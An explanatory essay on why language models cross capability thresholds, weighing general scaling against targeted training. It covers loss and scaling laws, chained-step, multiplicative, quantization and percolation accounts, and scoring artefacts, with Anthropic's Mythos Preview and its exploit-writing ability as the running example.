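# Whether capability thresholds in language models come from general scaling or targeted training, and why they are hard to predict

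## What a capability threshold is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it rather than programming each skill by hand, and then test it to find out what it can do. Sometimes a new model does well at an expert task that models one or two generations older nearly always failed. A capability threshold is the point at which a model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at a defined kind of task. Some researchers think models cross these thresholds because they improve at everything, while others suspect that developers trained them for the particular skill. Researchers also disagree about whether the crossings are as sudden as they look.

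In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into systems. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, almost never succeeded at writing exploits unaided. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model for these skills, and that they followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can produce a model that hacks without intending to, and the same could happen in other fields. If some of the training did target security work, however, the developer had a choice about it. Judging such a claim requires knowing something about how models are trained.

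### Pretraining and pretraining loss

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This process repeats for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label passages by subject, such as chemistry or law.

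The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the true token, given everything before it. Pretraining loss, as a measure of a finished pretrained model, is this same average on text that the model did not see in training. Other names for it are cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

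Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.10 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.025 after "I really like" (these numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 2.30 and 3.69, and their average, the loss, is 3.00. A better model that gives each word twice the probability has a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 20 for the weaker model and 10 for the better one. The weaker model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

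Greene uses base-2 logarithms, so the loss is measured in bits per token. It is also the space each token would take up, on average, if the text were compressed using the model's predictions. Predicting text better is therefore equivalent to compressing it better, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor.

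A loss figure is meaningful only for the text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Another company's figure, measured on different text split into different tokens, would not be comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's figures, makes the same objection.

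The formula has no term for any skill. Sums, legal arguments and computer code affect the loss only through the tokens they contribute to the average. When the loss falls, the model has become better at predicting something, but it is impossible to tell what from the loss alone.

What the loss does have is regularity. Across many models it follows what researchers call scaling laws. The online chapter *Scaling Laws* lists the three quantities that a development team controls: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic done in training. Against each of them the loss falls roughly as a power law. For compute C this means

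L = a × C⁻ᵇ

with a and b constants that the team estimates from experiments. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. (Fuller versions add a constant for the part of any text that no model could predict.) If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and after another tenfold increase to 2.38. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and buys slightly less, and nowhere along the line is there a jump.

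Teams rely on scaling laws for loss when they plan large training runs. They train a series of small models, fit a line to the results, and commit a year of a computing cluster's time based on what the line predicts for a larger model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a scaling law for loss does not show how that general strength translates into a specific ability, such as writing an exploit.

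### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining, and it has two main parts.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the attempts, has mattered most for reasoning and coding. For a mathematics problem, the model produces several attempts and the program compares each final answer with the known one. For a coding task, the program runs the code against a set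 of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Because no human needs to read the attempts, the developer can run enormous numbers of them. The model must already succeed sometimes, because if every attempt fails, it receives no reward to learn from.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the ordinary computer code around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and loops through reasoning and acting until the task is done. A better harness can raise a score without further training. The harness is part of elicitation, which is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, computing budget and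 fine-tuning that bring out what a model can do.

Descriptions of RL differ on whether it creates a skill or brings out one the pretrained model already has. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls OpenAI's first promising results with reasoning models, in mid-2023, as unlocking pretrained models' capability to form their own chains of thought (written-out intermediate steps). "Unlocking" implies that the capability was already there. Kaplan writes that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which makes RL sound more like the origin of the skill. Both descriptions fit the fact that scores rise after RL.

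A model's capability can rise a great deal with little change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. An account of thresholds based only on pretraining will therefore miss some of them.

### Three possible sources of a skill

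When a new model can do something that older ones could not, the skill may have come from general scaling, which means pretraining with more compute, more data or better methods, without aiming at any particular skill. It may instead have come from broad post-training, which means RL and fine-tuning on wide families of tasks such as coding, reasoning and computer use. Or it may have come from targeted training, in which the developer chooses data, practice tasks or examples to improve that one skill. With general scaling and broad post-training, the skill comes from transfer, which means that training on some tasks improves performance on others.

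If a skill comes from targeted training, a developer can leave that training out, and the skill should then be weaker or absent. A skill that comes with general scaling is much harder to avoid, and competitors whose models reach a similar loss should expect to get it too.

Pachocki writes that the techniques of modern AI, which may look from a distance like a collection aimed at specific capabilities, mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It says the field has been training capability through "endless benchmark targeting", and that the result resembles a large assembly of calculators more than a mathematician. Both are interpretations of the same products, not experimental results, and people who hold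 them would expect different things from the next model.

Whether training counts as general or targeted is a matter of degree and depends on the skill in question. To make a model better at writing exploits, for example, a developer could add more text of every sort to pretraining, raise the share of computer code in the mix, or reward the model for solving programming tasks, for finding and repairing security flaws, or for producing working exploits. Each of these is closer to the skill than the one before. Training on programming tasks is targeted if the skill is programming, but it is broad post-training if the skill is hacking. Training on repairing flaws is harder to classify, since Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help a model patch vulnerabilities also help it exploit them.

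So "we did not explicitly train for this", read strictly, rules out only rewards for exploits. It is compatible with a great deal of training on related tasks, and with pretraining text that contains security manuals and published attacks. Targeted training would also have been easy to set up in this field, because RL needs results that can be checked automatically and, as Carlini and colleagues note, a standard tool can confirm whether a memory flaw is real.

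### Two meanings of "emergence"

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "emergence", for which Krakauer and colleagues document two meanings. One is suddenness, the sense made popular by a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. In this sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Other studies call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it, and they have applied the word to numerical understanding, analogy and legal reasoning. As the table shows, an ability can be emergent in either sense without the other. Krakauer and colleagues report the figures for addition, and the other three cases are invented.

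| | Nobody trained for it | The developer trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Three-digit addition in early models: 1%, 8% and 80% correct at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters | A developer adds practice on one kind of logic puzzle, and the score goes from 5% to 90% in a single release |
| **Gradual** | Answers to legal questions improve by a few points with each larger model, though nobody chose legal material for it | Programming scores rise by a few points with each release as the developer adds coding practice |

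The two senses are easy to confuse. Carlini and colleagues write that the capabilities of Mythos Preview "have emerged very quickly", which is about speed, and a little later that they emerged as a consequence of general improvements, which is about origin. Evidence for the speed does not support the claim about origin, because one would also expect a sudden jump if the developer had just added targeted training.

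Krakauer and colleagues would drop both uses of "emergence". They argue that in the study of complex systems, the word means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description of it becomes possible, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules. This reorganisation need not be abrupt. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, replies in effect that neural networks do show emergence, since nobody can derive a network's behaviour from that of its neurons. Settling this disagreement would not show where a given skill came from.

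### Capability thresholds and policy thresholds

A capability threshold depends on both the model and the test. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent tries at a task will succeed at least once in a hundred tries about 63% of the time, so the threshold comes much earlier on a test that allows a hundred tries than on one that allows a single try. The harness also affects where the threshold falls.

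A policy threshold is a capability level that people choose, in a developer's safety policy or in a law, to trigger extra safeguards. It need not coincide with a capability threshold. Pachocki has proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, a developer would promise not to cross them until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss would be a proxy for capability that doesn't name any skill, so a model might cross several capability thresholds, or none, before reaching it. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would push developers to get more out of RL instead. Laws face a similar difficulty. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs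 were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Cotra and Denain report that the loss at OpenAI did fall only slowly from 2022 through 2025, but that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. A rule based on pretraining alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, which Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost entirely to post-training.

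Developers can also respond to a skill once they see it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and declined to release it publicly until safeguards existed, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model was already trained by then, and acting earlier would have required predicting the skill.

For any threshold, then, we need evidence of where the skill came from, how abrupt the change was, and whether anyone could have predicted it. The developer's account of the skill's origin is only a start, since outsiders rarely see the training data. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, which could mean either a sudden jump or continued rapid improvement. In a comment reprinted by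 Don't Worry About the Vase, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss on OpenAI's chart. Kaplan's observation that loss predicts a model's general strength is compatible with this.

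## Mathematical accounts of how steady improvement produces sudden thresholds

Pretraining loss falls smoothly, yet a new model may succeed at an expert task that its predecessor nearly always failed. Researchers have proposed several mathematical accounts of how this happens. In some, every part of a skill improves gradually, but the whole skill appears suddenly. In others, the parts themselves appear abruptly, or the skill appears when enough of them connect. What a forecaster would have to measure depends on which account is correct.

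### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. The model completes two steps with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

success = pⁿ

| Reliability per step (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
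| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | about 0% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the 50-step task, a model whose per-step success rate rises from 90% to 95% still fails more than 90% of the time. A further rise to 99% increases its success rate on the whole task from 8% to 61%, which crosses the capability threshold, although the per-step rate improved no faster than before.

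This makes forecasting hard. Because ln(success) = n × ln p, any error in the estimate of ln p is multiplied by n. If a forecaster knows only that the next model's per-step reliability will be between 0.97 and 0.99, its success rate on a 50-step task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Testing single steps improves the estimate of p slowly. Over 100 steps, a model at 0.97 makes three mistakes on average and a model at 0.99 makes one, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecaster also has to extrapolate p, because the next model does not exist yet.

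Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete with success rate s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 0.5, this gives a task length H of 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why time horizons (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate) have grown exponentially. Error typically falls as a power law in compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the time horizon grows at the same rate.

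*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the same assumption gives an AI agent a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. On a four-hour task, an agent's success rate would be 0.4% when its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is half an hour, 6% at one hour, 25% at two, 50% at four, and 71% at eight. Going from 6% to 71% takes three doublings of the horizon, or 21 months at the seven-month doubling time that researchers had measured by 2025. At that pace, chained steps alone would produce a fairly slow threshold. Crossing it within a single release would require faster improvement or an additional mechanism.

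The formula assumes that p stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues derived it under these assumptions, then tested models on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50% by turn 15. With a constant p of 0.99, its accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

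To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even after a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so long tasks are harder than pⁿ implies. A history full of errors lowered accuracy further, in larger models as much as in smaller ones, but not in models that reason in writing before they answer. A change in post-training can therefore lengthen the tasks a model completes without making it much better at any single step.

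If the model notices and fully undoes a mistake with probability r, each step ends well with probability p + (1 − p) × r, which replaces p in the formula. On the 50-step task with p = 0.97, the success rate is 22% if r is 0, 47% if r is 0.5 and 74% if r is 0.8. A model could therefore cross the threshold by learning to check its work, even if it makes as many mistakes as before, so a forecaster has to extrapolate both p and r.

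Recent agents seem to have a low r. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) started computer-using agents from states in which an earlier run had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks from a clean start, but the strongest models recovered from fewer than a quarter of the failed states. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

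*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors. In the formula the two are interchangeable, since raising r from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving the error rate. Recovery can therefore matter more only if it is easier to improve, and there is some evidence that it is. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, further fine-tuning on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery enabled a 35-billion-parameter model to beat the much stronger Kimi-K3 at rescuing Kimi-K3's own failed runs. At least in these experiments, recovery improved with targeted training but not with general success.

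Some tasks are not chains of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests the exponential formula on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, many of which depend on one correct mathematical idea and require little work after that. The paper treats the formula only as a null model, a baseline to measure departures from. Real models still came fairly close to the curve, which is a reason to use the formula as a first guess, though a good fit does not show that the puzzles were chains.

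### Skills that must work together

The parts of a task can also be skills that it requires all at once, rather than steps in a sequence. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with small diffusion models, which generate images. They trained the models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving out some combinations, and then asked for a missing one, a small blue triangle. Classifiers scored the shape, size and colour of each result. The sum of the three scores rose smoothly during training, but their product, which is high only when all three are high, stayed low and then rose sharply. The model had learned shape and size early, and the jump came when it learned to change colours.

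Okawa and colleagues also give a toy formula. If a model has probability p of learning each basic ability in any unit of training time, and never forgets one, then after time t it has all n of them with probability

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, a single ability is 65% likely to be in place after 10 units of time and 88% likely after 20. A skill that needs ten such abilities is 1% likely to be in place after 10 units, 27% after 20, and 65% after 30. The more abilities a skill needs, the longer its probability stays near zero and the more steeply it later rises. The delay is modest because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of abilities.

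Broad training could unlock an expert skill if that skill requires several general abilities at once. Suppose that writing an exploit requires coding (to understand the program), reasoning (to see how a flaw could be abused) and persistence (to keep going through dozens of failed attempts). If a model manages each of these half the time, independently, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. At 70% each, it succeeds 34% of the time, and at 90% each, 73%. Success can also rise sharply when only the weakest ability improves. With coding at 95%, reasoning at 90% and persistence at 10%, the success rate is 9%, and raising persistence to 80% increases it to 68%. A developer could produce that improvement by training the model on long, ordinary software projects, with no exploits in the data. Anthropic gives this kind of explanation for Mythos Preview, saying that its hacking skills followed from gains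 in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The numbers are invented, though, and the argument assumes that a model with all the parts can put them together. Okawa and colleagues found that this depends on the training data. In one training set, one attribute value appeared only in a picture of a triangle, and the model drew triangles when asked for circles. Fine-tuning did not fix this. They also caution against applying results from small models trained on coloured shapes directly to large generative models. The argument therefore shows only that an expert skill could arise without targeted training.

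Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from pretraining loss to analyze how skills combine. They imagine a long list of skills and a large collection of text passages, each requiring k skills drawn at random from the list. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions. One example asks who feared violence in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To answer, a reader must work out what "they" refers to and know something about permits, councils and demonstrations.

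The theory's main assumption is that the rate of wrong answers to such questions tracks excess loss, the part of the loss that remains after subtracting what no model could predict. Under a widely used scaling law, a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the excess loss. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and a version ten times larger makes them on 5%. If the passages are joined at random into pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on about 10% of the pairs, which is the smaller model's rate on single passages. Each joined passage calls on random pairs of skills, so the theory's guarantees about the smaller model's competence at single skills also hold for the larger model's competence at pairs. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantees to groups of four skills, and another to groups of eight.

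The arithmetic is close to that of chained steps, where doubling the number of steps and halving the error rate at each one leaves the chance of success about the same. The theory adds that a model can be competent at a combination of skills even if nobody trained it for that combination and the training text contained no example of it. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model masters 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be competent at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so the training text can have contained hardly any of them.

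The theory is less helpful for predicting individual thresholds. Arora and Goyal expect improvement on most tasks to be gradual, and prefer the term "slow emergence". Their guarantees cover most combinations of skills but not any particular one, and apply only to the kinds of text the model trained on. They divide text into clusters such as coding, science and news, and say the theory cannot predict how fast loss will fall within a cluster. Anyone trying to predict a hacking skill would need to know that rate.

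### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

In the accounts so far, gradual progress on the parts adds up to a sudden change in the whole. The quantization model of Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), set out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, works the other way round, with abrupt parts and a smooth whole. It rests on three hypotheses. The first is that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a small procedure, and that the model either has a piece or lacks it. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that training picks them up in order of usefulness. The third is that the frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law. The kth most common has frequency

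pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

with α a positive constant. If α is 0.4, the 100th quantum comes up about 25 times less often than the 10th.

A power law for the loss then follows in a few lines. Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and costs b while the model lacks that quantum and a smaller amount, a, once it has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta pays a on every prediction those cover and b on the rest. The share of the rest is the sum of all the frequencies after the nth, and that sum is proportional to n^−α. The average loss is therefore

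L = a + c × n^−α

where c is another constant. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power law in size, as real scaling laws do.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether this can happen with an artificial problem made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out which three of 100 binary digits mattered and whether their sum was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law. The networks went abruptly from failure to success on each subtask, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

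The average is predictable here for the same reason that a life insurer can predict the number of deaths among its customers without knowing who will die. On an endless list of quanta with α = 0.4, the 1,000th matters for about one prediction in 50,000, so learning it barely moves the loss. The next one is only about 0.14% less common, so the loss curve looks the same if a network learns the two in the opposite order. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that networks differing only in their random starting values did learn the parts of a problem in different orders.

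In principle, the rough order in which capabilities appear can be predicted, and Michaud and colleagues suggest doing this by estimating how often each capability would help to predict the training text. But nobody has a list of the quanta in human language or knows which ones an expert task requires. The model does explain why some tasks are learned more abruptly than others. A task is learned suddenly if it depends on one quantum or on several of similar frequency, and gradually if its quanta differ widely in frequency.

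The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They take this to suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta. They also concede that a gradual underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. When they grouped 10,000 tokens by the way the smallest model predicted them, the sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of −1.24, whereas the theory required −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

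*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but in its "Domino" model they are learned one after another instead of in parallel, which gives a different exponent for how loss falls during training. A smooth loss curve alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of the underlying skills.

### Connections that suddenly join up

Another group of models uses ideas from the physics of phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. The central idea is percolation, in which steadily adding links between random pairs of points abruptly changes how connected the whole network is. At first the links form many small, separate clusters. Once the average point has more than one link, a single large cluster appears and grows quickly. In a very large network, this cluster contains almost none of the points at an average of one link, 58% of them at 1.5 links, and 80%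 at two.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied percolation theory to a small language model trained on an invented language. The language had a grammar and rules about which properties each thing could have, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. Suppose the training text says that men walk, that men are stoic and that lawyers walk, but never mentions a stoic lawyer. A model can infer that lawyers may be stoic by following the links from lawyer to walking to man to stoic. Most such paths are broken when the model has seen few examples, but enough examples connect nearly everything within a class, and the model can then judge combinations it has never seen.

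In percolation theory, the transition comes at about √(E × K) observed pairs for E things and K properties. A class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs would be enough. Quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of observed pairs needed. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this square-root pattern in the model's ability to match things with properties. The result is notable because few accounts of sudden learning predict in advance how the timing will shift.

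The prediction failed for a related task, unscrambling jumbled sentences. The time the model took to learn this was proportional to K^1.5, so with four times as many properties it took eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the exponent changed again when they doubled the number of things. So even in a language they had designed, they could predict when the model would learn the underlying structure but not when it would learn a skill that used it.

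*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models* (2024) treats skills as points in a network, arranged in levels from basic to advanced. A task that draws on one level becomes possible quite suddenly, when the skills at that level become connected. Performance on a task that mixes levels is a weighted average of the curves for those levels, so it rises more smoothly. Most professional work presumably mixes levels, so the sharpest thresholds would be more likely on narrow tests than in whole jobs.

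Researchers separately dispute whether these thresholds should be called "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison with phase transitions because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers a huge amount of interdependent text and billions of interdependent parameters. It is also unclear whether models have distinct phases, or whether a jump in a score reflects any reorganisation inside the network. Some jumps may come from the choice of metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues have argued. Krakauer and colleagues also give an example of a sudden improvement that nobody would call emergence, in which an unfinished computer program does nothing useful until the programmer adds the final control loop.

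The counterexample fits the multiplicative accounts fairly well, since the system begins to work when the last missing skill arrives and nothing else has to change. Before calling a capability emergent, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network, such as a compressed representation that the model actually uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, or rules learned on one task that solve another. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, offers some support for separating emergence from suddenness. McKenzie defines an emergent property as a novel one that the parts do not have, and notes that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability as necessary or sufficient for such novelty.

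Lubana and colleagues partly meet the demand. Their definition of emergence requires several tasks to improve suddenly and together, at the same moment that the model acquires a structure underlying the data. In their experiment, the model's grammar became reliable first and the narrower skills followed. But they inferred the structure largely from the model's output, so a strict critic could still ask what had changed inside the model.

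### What data would tell the accounts apart

A jump in a single score between two releases fits all of these accounts, so varying the task would be more informative. If evaluators add steps of the same kind to a task, the chain model predicts that the logarithm of the success rate will fall in a straight line. Results above the line would suggest that the language model corrects its mistakes, while results below it would suggest that reliability declines as the task goes on.

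Evaluators can also test the components of an expert skill separately on each new model. If the skills combine multiplicatively, the product of the component scores should roughly match the score on the whole task, and a jump in that score should coincide with progress on the weakest component. Training a model on that component alone should be enough to cause the jump. A model that does well on every component but still fails the whole task would be evidence against this account. Such a model might lack a skill that nobody tested, or the ability to combine the skills it has.

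The quantization and percolation models make different predictions, which researchers can test on small language models, where they control the training data. If skills are separate quanta, as in the quantization model, making one skill twice as common in the data should roughly halve the training needed to learn it, with little effect on unrelated skills. If a shared structure is the bottleneck, as in the percolation model, performance on several tasks should improve at about the same time, and the delay before it improves should depend on how many things and properties the structure has to connect.

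Even a clean jump on a carefully chosen task does not show whether a model has learned one reusable computation or acquired several partial ones together (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026). The difference matters for forecasts because a reusable computation should also improve performance on other tasks, including untested ones. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look inside the network, which outsiders can do only when the developer releases the parameters.

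## Whether test scores across model sizes really jump

Since 2022, researchers have debated whether test scores really jump as language models grow or only appear to because of how people score the tests. Most of the early evidence comes from models that developers pretrained at several sizes and tested with little or no post-training, so it mainly concerns general scaling. Those models were far weaker than today's, but the arguments about measurement still apply.

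### The first reports of jumps

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, pointed out that developers could predict a larger model's loss but not which skills it would have. One of its examples was the jump in three-digit addition described earlier, in OpenAI's GPT-3. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The third example, from Google's programming models, is less convincing. When the model doubled in size, the share of generated programs that solved the problem rose sharply, from 6% to 13%, but most of the programs still failed.

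A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and popularised the word "emergent" for skills that appear suddenly with scale. In these cases, the score stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Most of the paper's graphs plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The models came from several families, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

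On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA needed about five times as much, 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). The scale at which a skill appears therefore varies between models, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. In one example soon after, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

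On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or its next-token training might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design but more training compute, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would have failed to predict this result, and the design change its developers proposed wasn't needed to beat chance.

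Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could exaggerate a jump. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were no better than chance. They did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. They also could not tell from the loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

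### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. They start from a scaling law in which the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−L). If all five tokens of an answer must be right, the model succeeds with probability p⁵. The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is 5 × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

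Suppose two models are asked to add 7,846 and 5,379, which makes 13,225. One answers 13,235 and the other answers 90,000. Exact-match scoring gives both zero. If each digit is a token, edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, is one for the first and five for the second.

The table applies the formulas to the four sizes of GPT-3 that Schaeffer and colleagues could test. The losses are invented. They start at 2 per digit for the smallest model and are inversely proportional to the square root of model size.

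| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average wrong digits (of five) | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.00 | 14% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.04 | 35% | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.46 | 63% | 1.8 | 10% |
| 175 billion | 0.09 | 91% | 0.4 | 64% |

The number of wrong digits falls by 1.1 to 1.4 with each step up in model size, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero for two models and then climbs to 64%. A small test and a gap in model sizes make the climb look even more sudden. On a test of 50 sums, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would most likely get none right, and the smallest model would average one right answer in about 22,000 sums, so both would appear to lack the skill completely. There is also no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so a graph cannot show how accuracy rises in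 between.

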